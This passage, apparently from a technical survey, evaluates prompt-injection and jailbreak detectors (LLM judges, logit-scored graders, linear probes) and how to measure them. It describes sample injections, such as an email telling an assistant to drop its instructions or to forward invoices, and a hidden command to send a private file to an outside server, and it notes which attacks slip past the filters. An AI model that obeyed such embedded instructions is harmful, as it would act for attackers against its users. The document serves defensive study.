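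Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, deal with this by asking several times. Their instructions tell the judge to explain its reasoning and then to end with "yes" if the prompt could be dangerous to answer or could be an attempt to trick the model, and otherwise with "no". Each "yes" adds 2 points and each "no" subtracts 1. The system blocks the prompt if the total is positive. With five runs, two votes against the prompt are enough:

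2 · 2 − 3 · 1 = 1

With 25 runs, it takes nine. In both cases, slightly more than a third of the votes can block a prompt.

Repeated voting can make a mediocre judge much more reliable. If a judge outputs "yes" for a certain attack 60% of the time and each run is independent, voting would block the attack 91% of the time with five runs and 99.6% of the time with 25. A harmless prompt that gets a mistaken "yes" in 5% of runs would be refused only about 2% of the time with five runs. Voting doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time, as happened in the experiments when one harmful prompt got a "no" in all five runs.

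Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a family of jailbreaks that randomly change characters in a harmful request. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with five runs, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 25. The table shows the share of prompts blocked, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prompts | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks that had worked on leading models | 1,045 | 100% (99.65–100) | 100% (99.65–100) |
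| Jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 99.90% (99.44–100) | 99.80% (99.28–99.98) |
| Altered requests that had failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 99.50% (98.84–99.84) | 100% (99.63–100) |
| Altered requests not tried on any model | 1,590 | 99.94% (99.65–100) | 99.94% (99.65–100) |
| Harmful requests without alterations | 159 | 100% (97.71–100) | 98.74% (95.53–99.85) |
| Normal prompts | 250 | 0% (0–1.46) | 0.40% (0.01–2.21) |

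In the second row, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, acting as a judge, blocked 998 of 1,000 prompts that had got past it as an assistant. A model can apparently detect an attack that would otherwise succeed against it, if its only task is to look for one. Armstrong and colleagues argue that attackers face conflicting demands, because a prompt has to be clear enough for the target model to follow but obscure enough for the judge to miss.

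These results are less general than they appear. All the altered prompts come from one attack family and the same small set of harmful requests. The 1,590 untried prompts are ten versions each of 159 requests, but the confidence intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, so they are probably too narrow. The random changes also make the text look odd, and Armstrong and colleagues suspect that this makes the judge more likely to flag it. A fluent jailbreak would not have that disadvantage. The 250 normal prompts are also too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean wrongly refusing 10,000 of every million harmless prompts.

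#### How much the instructions matter

Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and varied only its instructions. He tested four sets of instructions, each on 10,054 prompts, a mixture of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request, no examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
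| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the judge to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security-analyst version flagged almost everything that looked like an email, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so Anna would hardly ever get a summary. The jump from 11% to 93% therefore doesn't show that the judge became eight times better at telling attacks from harmless text. Naming the attack did improve the judge, since it doubled detection and reduced false positives. A judge's published detection rate is hard to interpret without the exact instructions the judge was given.

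Fomin also tried asking the judge to reason before answering, as Armstrong and colleagues did. On attack prompts, the reply always broke off before the verdict, so he left that version out. A developer who uses a reasoning judge has to allow a long enough reply to include the verdict and decide how to handle a prompt when the reply has no verdict.

#### Reading a score instead of a verdict

A judge that outputs only "yes" or "no" gives the developer no threshold to adjust. Fomin treats this as a general weakness of judges, but SelfGrader, a filter by Zhang and colleagues, avoids it. SelfGrader has the model grade a prompt from 0 to 100, then reads the logits for the numbers instead of the grade the model writes. Logits are the raw values from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token.

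The filter works as follows:

1. It asks how malicious the prompt is and converts the logits for the 101 possible grades into probabilities.
2. It takes the average grade, weighted by those probabilities. If 90 has a probability of 0.7 and 60 has a probability of 0.3, the result is 81.
3. It asks separately how benign the prompt is and calculates a second average in the same way.
4. It combines the two with equal weight and blocks the prompt if the result is above 50.

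With s⁺ for the malicious grade and s⁻ for the benign grade, the combined score is:

s = 0.5 · s⁺ + 0.5 · (100 − s⁻)

A prompt with a malicious grade of 81 and a benign grade of 25 would score 0.5 · 81 + 0.5 · (100 − 25) = 78. Before averaging, the filter keeps only the 20 most likely grades, so that many tiny probabilities cannot skew the score.

Zhang and colleagues put graded example prompts into the instructions to show the model what deserves a given grade, such as 70. These examples, the filter's adversarial anchors, cover different kinds of harm and levels of severity. The following table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system. The figures for attacks are averages over six jailbreak families against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

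| Version | Attack success rate | Attacks that passed the filter | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete filter | 0.11% | 2.51% | 1.91% |
| Without example prompts | 7.32% | 70.27% | 0.70% |
| Without the benign grade | 0.05% | 1.16% | 29.26% |
| Without the malicious grade | 8.08% | 48.47% | 0.17% |

With no filter, only 9.98% of the attacks succeeded, because the target model refused the rest on its own. The filter without examples let 70% of attacks through and reduced the success rate only to 7.32%. Adding examples made the filter strong but produced a few more false positives.

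Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough examples, the score will probably be close to the ideal grade. The size of the gap depends on several error terms, and the formula multiplies two of them by 100, while the score itself only runs from 0 to 100. If the model's own error were 0.1, that error alone would allow the score to be off by 10 points. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the examples work.

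### Linear probes on the target model's activations

A linear probe uses numbers from inside the target model, whereas the methods described so far examine the prompt from outside it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers change from layer to layer as the model combines information from different parts of the text.

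Fomin used probes on several models. His main one, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each. He ran each prompt through the model and recorded the activations in the last layer at the final token of the user's message. That token comes after all the others in the message, so its activations can reflect everything in the prompt. He then trained a logistic regression on these numbers, with the same formula as for embeddings:

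score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations. If there were only two, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score would be about 0.82. The real calculation uses 4,096 activations but is otherwise the same. Training sets only the probe's 4,097 numbers (the weights and the constant) and doesn't change the target model.

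The score measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state on the attack prompts in the training data. Fomin stresses that it does not predict whether the model would obey or refuse the prompt. A high score on a jailbreak would still count as a detection even if the model would have refused it.

Probes have two advantages over the judges in Fomin's experiment. They give a continuous score, so the developer can choose a threshold, and they can take as input the complete conversation in the target model's own format, including tool descriptions and tool results. On the test with 10,054 prompts, the probe detected 68.2% of indirect injections and flagged 3.4% of harmless prompts. The judge with three examples detected 46.0% at almost the same false-positive rate. Fomin compared his own method with a small judge model, and a stronger judge might have done better.

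Where a probe reads the activations can greatly affect detection. On one dataset of email injections, moving the reading point by four tokens cut detection from 71% to 29%, and no single position worked best for every dataset. Each probe also works with only one model, because another model's activations mean something different.

The biggest obstacle to using a probe is that companies that sell language models over the internet usually don't give customers the activations. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the main one and attaching the probe to that, or using a probe to help develop a text classifier. With the first option, the developer has to pay for a second model, and the score no longer reflects what happens inside the main one.

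Chen and colleagues propose a related method that needs less access. It measures the target model's confidence in the first token of its answer, on the theory that a jailbreak creates a conflict and leaves the model less certain. With this check, a batch of harmless prompts took 396 seconds instead of 394. On its own, first-token confidence can rank harmless prompts as more suspicious than jailbreaks, as perplexity can. For readable machine-generated jailbreaks, its AUC was 0.89 on Llama2-7B but 0.17 on Vicuna-7B. Adding a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt raised the AUC on Vicuna-7B to 0.80.

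The following table compares the five main methods.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The text, and any language model that reports token probabilities | One pass through that model | Misses fluent attacks and can rank predictable ones below harmless text |
| Embedding classifier | The text, and an embedding model | One embedding per prompt and a small calculation | Attacks and harmless prompts overlap, so it misses many attacks |
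| Fine-tuned text classifier | The text | Labeled prompts for training, then one pass through a fairly small model | Follows its training data, and may miss whole kinds of attack or flag most harmless text |
| Language model as judge | The text; logits too if it reads a numerical score | From one or two calls per prompt up to 25 with repeated votes | Small changes to the instructions shift both error rates |
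| Linear probe | Activations from the target model or a substitute | Very little if the target processes the prompt anyway, otherwise a second model | Depends on the layer and token chosen, and does worse on datasets that it did not train on |

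## How should a filter's scores be measured?

Some of the tests described so far report an AUC, while others report a detection rate and a false-positive rate. A filter can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Ranking and blocking

The AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the threshold in steps and plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each one.

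The area under the ROC curve covers all false-positive rates, including thresholds that would block half of all harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda therefore separate ranking quality from the decision to allow or block a prompt, which must keep false positives within a limit. Testers commonly measure that decision by the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. They find the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of harmless prompts, then calculate the share of attacks it flags.

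Suppose that two imaginary filters each score 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 score 0.99 and 90 score 0.85 | 80 score 0.99 and 20 score 0.30 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 score 0.95 and 980 score below 0.50 | 500 score 0.40 and 500 score 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 10% | 80% |

Filter A's ten highest-scoring attacks outrank all 1,000 harmless prompts, and the other 90 outrank 980 of them:

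AUC = (10 · 1,000 + 90 · 980) / (100 · 1,000) = 0.982

But a limit of 1% allows only ten false alarms. Twenty harmless prompts score 0.95, so the threshold has to be higher than that, and only ten attacks score above it. Filter B ranks 20 attacks too low, which reduces its AUC, but a threshold of 0.5 catches the other 80 with no false alarms.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports a real case of this with Sheltron, a small classifier for text that agents read. Giving Sheltron the user's request along with each tool output raised its AUC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its detection rate at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the classifier may have had no training for it. Still, a developer who compared the two setups by AUC would have picked the one that catches fewer than half as many attacks at that false positive rate.

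### How many alarms are real

A filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are in the traffic. Take 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate:

- attacks flagged: 0.90 · 1,000 = 900
- harmless prompts flagged: 0.01 · 999,000 = 9,990
- precision: 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

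Only about one in 12 flagged prompts is an attack. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the same filter would have a precision of 99%.

Detecting every attack would raise precision only to 9%, because the 9,990 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, even at the original detection rate.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, report a similar drop for filters they trained themselves. Their best filter, based on DeBERTa, has an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts, slightly more than half of which are attacks. With nine harmless prompts for every attack, its precision would be 0.893. With 999, as in the example above, it would be 0.070, so about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false.

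The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged prompts. A reviewer who checks each one spends most of their time on harmless prompts. If the wrapper blocks them automatically instead, 9,990 harmless prompts are refused.

A blocked tool output can end an assistant's whole task, so Liu also counts the tasks that false alarms would stop. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, ProtectAI's filter flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. That would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a task typically involves several outputs and one false alarm is enough to stop it.

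### What a score of 0.9 means

A filter is well calibrated if its scores match how often prompts are attacks. Among prompts that score about 0.9, about 90% should be attacks. To measure this, testers sort prompts into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its actual share of attacks. If 100 prompts have an average score of 0.9 but only 70 are attacks, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size.

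Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfident scores. With z for the classifier's raw output and T for a constant chosen on separate data, the corrected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

If z is 4, the original score is 0.98, and a T of 2 lowers it to 0.88. Shire and Kim found that a T of about 2 suited their DeBERTa filter and roughly halved its calibration error, from 0.0114 to 0.0052. The filter still flagged the same harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign. The division also keeps the prompts in the same order, so better calibration makes a score easier to interpret, but this method can't make the filter better at telling attacks from harmless text.

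Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of prompts. If half the prompts in a test set are attacks, a calibrated score of 0.9 is nine times as common among attacks as among harmless prompts. In traffic with one attack for every 999 harmless prompts, the odds that a prompt with this score is an attack are 9 to 999. That is a probability of less than 1%, so an owner who read the score as a 90% probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

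### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the testers choose. Recipes and trivia questions are easy to tell from attacks. Hard negatives, harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, show whether a filter has learned more than a list of words.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented NotInject, the set of hard negatives that Datta and Rajasekar also used, and a filter trained to handle such prompts. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In an earlier version, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), the filter was called InjecGuard. The two releases appear to be the same model, because Liu (a different author) got identical scores from them on every input.

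Li and Liu built NotInject in three steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out words that ranked much higher among the injections.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed words with no particular link to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the remaining words, and this process produced 113 trigger words such as "ignore".
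3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three trigger words, with 113 sentences for each number. The model and then human reviewers checked that the sentences were safe.

They ran existing filters on the resulting 339 prompts, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. The table converts their accuracy figures into error and detection rates.

| Filter | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
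|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

ProtectAI's filter shows the effect of trigger words most clearly, since it flagged three times as many NotInject prompts as ordinary ones. The first three filters flagged most ordinary prompts too, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Llama Guard 3 flagged the fewest NotInject prompts but missed 72% of attacks.

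#### How PIGuard's training works

Li and Liu trained a DeBERTa classifier on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word with no context is not an attack, so if the classifier flagged a token, it had wrongly learned to treat that token as an attack. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch.

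This reduced the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 35.7% to 12.7% and raised the detection rate from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training from scratch made a large difference, since the old classifier still flagged 31.9% after further training on the new data. A more general method for reducing reliance on shortcuts did almost as well on NotInject but lowered the detection rate to 65.5%.

This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the 1,000 training texts and the NotInject prompts, using the same instructions and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. The filter may partly have learned to recognize harmless text produced this way.

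Shire and Kim found signs of this problem in a similar experiment. Their test set has 600 hard negatives written for the purpose and 872 prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, chosen because they deal with subjects such as security or system prompts. They added 419 purpose-written hard negatives to the training data of two filters and measured how many of the test prompts each filter flagged:

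| Filter | Purpose-written, before → after | Public collections, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on prompts like those in the training data but made little difference on other prompts. Training on hard negatives from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test it. The rates of 31% and 39% don't estimate the false alarm rate in normal traffic, because the prompts were chosen for their subject.

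Liu's results suggest that PIGuard raises many false alarms that trigger words don't explain. It gave a score of 1.00 to a tool output containing only a notice that a password had been updated, and it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs.

#### Other tests on hard negatives

A change that catches more attacks can also produce more false positives on hard negatives. Munirathinam added a detector that compares prompts with known attacks word by word and allows for synonyms. On one public test set, F1 rose from 0.033 to 0.378 with no new false positives, but on the hard negatives in NotInject, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

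Some recent safety filters do much better on NotInject than those in the 2024 tests. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts. Another filter, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Each group has only 113 prompts, so false alarms rose from 2 to 12.

Code can cause false alarms as well. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports that all three blocked at least one harmless request to review code:

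| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Of those, code reviews | Jailbreak set blocked, of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 114 |

Platform 3 blocked only two more prompts from the jailbreak set than Platform 2, but it also blocked 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of which were maths questions. Palo Alto Networks sells products of this kind, so it has an interest in showing the weaknesses of built-in filters. The tests ended before 10 March 2025. They used the strictest settings, which probably caused more false alarms than users would normally see.

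### What the labels count

Studies often measure jailbreak detection with two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, that contain mostly plain harmful requests. Fomin classes AdvBench as direct harmful requests and notes that benchmarks commonly combine both sets with WildJailbreak, a collection of actual jailbreaks. The 123 prompts that Unit 42 calls jailbreaks also include direct requests, such as how to create a keylogger, a program that records what someone types.

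Counting plain requests as jailbreaks can reverse a comparison between filters. Suppose that a set of 100 "jailbreaks" contains 70 plain requests and 30 real jailbreaks. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter might flag all the plain requests and miss every real jailbreak, for a detection rate of 70%. A filter that looks for attack wording might flag only the real jailbreaks, for a detection rate of 30%, although it would be the better jailbreak filter.

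Injection sets can contain jailbreaks too. Shire and Kim divide their injections into six types. One type is role play, which uses a persona or fictional setting to get around the model's instructions, and it makes up 15% of the attacks in their main collection. Each prompt gets the first label that fits in a fixed order. Explicit overrides come before role play, so an attack that uses both counts only as an override.

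Another problem arises when all the prompts in a dataset have the same label. In Fomin's benchmark, six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. If all the emails in a test are harmless, a filter can get them right by learning to label anything that looks like an email as harmless. It would then miss an injection in Tom's email.

### Presence or effect

Most test sets label a prompt as an attack even if the attack fails. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether detectors respond to the presence of an injection or to its effect on the target model. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. A language model judged each response twice, with a further check if the judgments disagreed or were unclear. An attack counted as successful only if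 the target model visibly followed the injected instructions. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

The table compares five methods that read the target model's internal state. It gives each method's AUC for telling successful attacks from harmless prompts, and for telling unsuccessful attacks from the same harmless prompts.

| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful / unsuccessful | Gemma: successful / unsuccessful |
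|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether activations at the end of the prompt resemble those for injected prompts | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Whether attack-related concepts appear in the model's activations | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | How far attention shifts away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | Whether outside text resembles a system message inside the model | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
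| Exposure probe | Whether activations just before the answer show that the model has met an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens detected unsuccessful attacks better, and the other three methods detected successful attacks better. A single AUC for all attacks would not show this difference. On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same AUC for all attacks combined (0.793 and 0.794), but Attention Tracker is far better at detecting successful attacks.

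Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for a probe to detect and for the target model to reject. A subtler one may leave weaker signs of an attack but influence the answer more. Text filters trained, like PIShield, on labels that mark whether an attack is present may have the same problem, but this study did not test them.

The link to success could still come from other differences between the two groups of attacks, such as length or wording. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with reworked versions that succeeded. The reworked versions were all made with the same recipe and make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might respond partly to the recipe. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the five methods to a common prompt format, so the table doesn't show how well the methods work in their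 original form.

Other studies that Gupta and Tembey cite support the distinction between detecting an attack and predicting whether it will succeed. In work by Qin and colleagues (2026), a probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly (AUC 1.000) but was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed (AUC 0.707). A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953. Detectors can therefore predict an attack's success to some extent, but a high detection rate doesn't show that they do.

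### A test protocol

A developer who wants to compare filters could proceed as follows:

1. Separate the attack types. Report a detection rate for harmful requests, jailbreaks, direct injections, indirect injections and prompt extraction. If the target model also runs in the test, report successful and unsuccessful attacks separately.

2. Remove duplicates between training and test data, including close paraphrases. Shire and Kim keep all versions of a source prompt on the same side of the split. Removing exact copies is not enough. Liu found that PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half of BIPIA, a public set of indirect injections. Testing only on BIPIA's other half lowered PIGuard's detection rate from 97.9% to just 95.1%, because both halves came from the same process. On AgentDojo's attacks, its rate was 2.1%.

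3. Fix the threshold before testing, using separate harmless prompts. Liu set thresholds on the same harmless prompts used for the results, and acknowledges that this favours the filters. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set a threshold for at most 1% false positives and tests on the rest, which is fairer but imprecise. With one false alarm in 100 queries, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost 0% to 5.4%. Choose a new threshold after any retraining, too. When Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa filter five times, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

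4. Include hard negatives, and report them separately from ordinary harmless prompts. Use some from real traffic as well as purpose-written ones. For an assistant with tools, add harmless tool outputs and count how many tasks the filter would stop.

5. State how the results treat missing verdicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, generally leaves failed, refused and malformed replies out of its rates. In a live system, the wrapper still has to block or allow those prompts.

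6. Report intervals. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the tester draws thousands of random samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate for each. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. For the 31.4% of public prompts that Shire and Kim's DeBERTa filter flagged, it runs from 28.8% to 34.2%. If several prompts come from the same task or source, the tester should resample whole groups, because related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones.

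The number of harmless prompts in a test limits how low a false-positive rate it can establish. Even if the filter flags none of them, a tester needs about 300 independent harmless prompts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

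## Does a filter that blocks jailbreaks also block prompt injections?

Usually it doesn't. Fomin tested four ready-made filters and a language model acting as a judge. Three of the five caught between 48% and 74% of jailbreaks but at most 38% of indirect prompt injections. Fomin works for a security vendor and was also testing his own detector, so he had a reason to show where existing filters fail, but the datasets are public and he released his test code.

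| Filter | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |

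Llama Guard 3 is a language model that Meta trained to recognise dangerous content in conversations. It caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but fewer than three in ten jailbreaks or indirect injections. The judge, which had only a basic instruction to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe, did better than Llama Guard on jailbreaks and much worse on injections.

ProtectAI's and Deepset's filters again fail in opposite ways. Of the four filters with a tolerable false-positive rate, ProtectAI's was the best at detecting jailbreaks, but it missed every harmful request. Deepset's filter also flagged most harmless prompts, so its high detection rates don't show that it can tell either kind of attack from ordinary text.

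The filters ran at different false-positive rates, so the table can't be used to rank them fairly. Comparisons within a row are safer because each row shows one filter at one setting.

The perfect scores for password extraction may not show that the filter detected the attacks. Fomin put the same system prompt, which contains a secret password and forbids the model to reveal it, before each of these roughly 10,000 attacks, and gave Prompt Guard 2 the whole conversation as plain text. A filter that flagged the wording of that system prompt would score 100% whatever the user typed. The test included no harmless prompts with the same system prompt, so its results can't rule this out.

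Prompt Guard also missed many injections in a second set of tests. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) ran a version of it on four datasets of indirect injections, and it missed between 28.0% and 53.8% of them. Of two detectors built for prompt injection, DataSentinel missed at most 2.3% and PromptLocate at most 8.0%. The comparison doesn't include false-positive rates, so we can't tell whether these two are accurate or, like Deepset's filter, flag too much harmless text.

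### How the mix of attacks decides the result

A single detection rate for "attacks" depends on how many of each type the testers included. Suppose that 80% of the attacks in a test are plain harmful requests, 10% are jailbreaks and 10% are indirect injections. With the rates in the table, Llama Guard would catch:

0.80 · 97.4% + 0.10 · 28.9% + 0.10 · 27.4% = 83.6%

If only 10% are harmful requests and the other two types make up 45% each, the same filter at the same threshold would catch:

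0.10 · 97.4% + 0.45 · 28.9% + 0.45 · 27.4% = 35.1%

The same calculation for the other filters, leaving out Deepset's because of its false positives, gives these results:

| Filter | Mostly harmful requests (80/10/10) | Mostly jailbreaks and injections (10/45/45) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 84% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 75% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 38% | 42% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8% | 37% |

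In the first test, Llama Guard looks more than twice as good as Prompt Guard 2. In the second, it comes last, and only about seven points separate the four filters. If jailbreaks and injections are equally common, Llama Guard outperforms Prompt Guard 2 when plain harmful requests make up more than about 20% of the attacks.

A "jailbreak" test made up mainly of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench resembles the first mix. An assistant that reads email may face a mix closer to the second, or one with hardly any harmful requests. A developer can recalculate the total for the attacks they expect if they have separate rates for each type, but not if they have only a vendor's combined figure.

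### Subject, wording and source

The differences between filters make more sense once we separate what each one looks for. A content filter such as Llama Guard looks for forbidden subjects. A pattern filter looks for manipulative wording, such as an attempt to cancel earlier instructions. But what makes a text a prompt injection is its source: it gives the model an instruction that its author had no authority to give. Here is how these signs appear in some harmless stand-ins for attacks on Anna's email assistant:

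| Text | Forbidden subject? | Manipulative wording? | Instruction from someone without authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna asks outright for an insulting rhyme | Yes | No | No |
| Anna asks for the rhyme as a speech in a play | Yes, but less obvious | Yes | No |
| Tom's email tells any assistant to drop its instructions and write "pineapple" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tom's email asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice | No | No | Yes |

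A content filter has a good chance of catching the first text and some chance of catching the second. A pattern filter could catch the second and third. The fourth contains little that either filter could detect.

The fourth case would be difficult even for a much better text classifier. Anna might type "forward the latest invoice to this address" herself, in which case the assistant should do it. If a filter receives only that sentence, it has to give the same score whether Anna or Tom wrote it. Any threshold that blocks Tom's instruction also blocks Anna's, so for sentences like this the filter's detection rate equals its false-positive rate. More training data can't help, because the sentence doesn't indicate who wrote it.

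The figures for ready-made filters fit this explanation fairly well. Llama Guard's detection rate falls from 97.4% to 28.9% when a jailbreak's framing surrounds the forbidden request, and the rate is about as low for injections, which may contain no forbidden request. ProtectAI trained its filter on prompt injections, and the filter apparently responds to wording. It flags most jailbreaks but no plain harmful requests, and it misses most injections inside emails, code and tables. One possible reason for these misses is that its training examples were mostly injections typed by users, but the results can't confirm that.

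Text filters can still catch some injections, because many attackers use obvious wording. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than a third of the indirect injections with almost no false alarms, probably because some of them look like attacks wherever they appear. The injections it misses probably include a larger share of ordinary-looking instructions than the ones it catches.

#### Giving the filter the source

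The wrapper usually has a record of which text came from the user and which from an email, so it could pass that information to the filter, but many filters have no proper way to accept it. Llama Guard 3 requires messages to alternate strictly between a user and an assistant, so Fomin had to attach the system prompt to the first user message and couldn't represent a tool's result at all. For Prompt Guard 2, he wrote the sender's name before each message and joined everything into one text, which the filter processed in pieces of 512 tokens. The highest-scoring piece determined the result. A piece from the middle of a long email thread might contain no label showing who wrote it.

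Fomin could not test either filter on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated tasks in which a tool's result contains the attacker's instruction. He could test the judge, because he described the tools to it in ordinary text, but it detected only 21.5% of the attacks. Information about the tools was evidently not enough for a model told only to say whether the prompt was safe.

A source label is also not enough to identify a prompt injection. Tom's email may ask Anna to send him a report by Friday, and a good summary should mention that. The instruction comes from an outside source, but it is addressed to Anna and becomes a problem only if the assistant carries it out without her approval. Blocking every instruction in an email would block much ordinary office email, so a filter also has to check whom the instruction addresses and whether it fits what Anna asked for.

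### Target models also judge the source by wording

Target models receive source labels, called role tags, that mark each part of a prompt as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, yet these tags have surprisingly little effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML, 2026) argues that prompt injection works because models infer the source of a text from how it sounds, even when the tag gives a different source.

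To measure this, Ye and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations, as Fomin did, but to recognise roles instead of attacks:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one for each role.
2. They put a different role tag around each copy, so that the copies differed only in their tags.
3. They trained the probe to tell from a token's activations which tag surrounded it.

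For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. A high probability for "user" means that the model represents the token much as it represents text inside user tags. Because the five copies had the same wording, the probe could not learn that questions usually come from users or that technical data usually comes from tools.

Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. If the models had relied on the tags, the probability for "user" should have dropped to nearly zero. Instead, it averaged 76% to 88% on the four models tested, while the probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%.

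The measure also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials in which the model's activations least resembled those for user text, and in 70% of the trials in which the resemblance was strongest.

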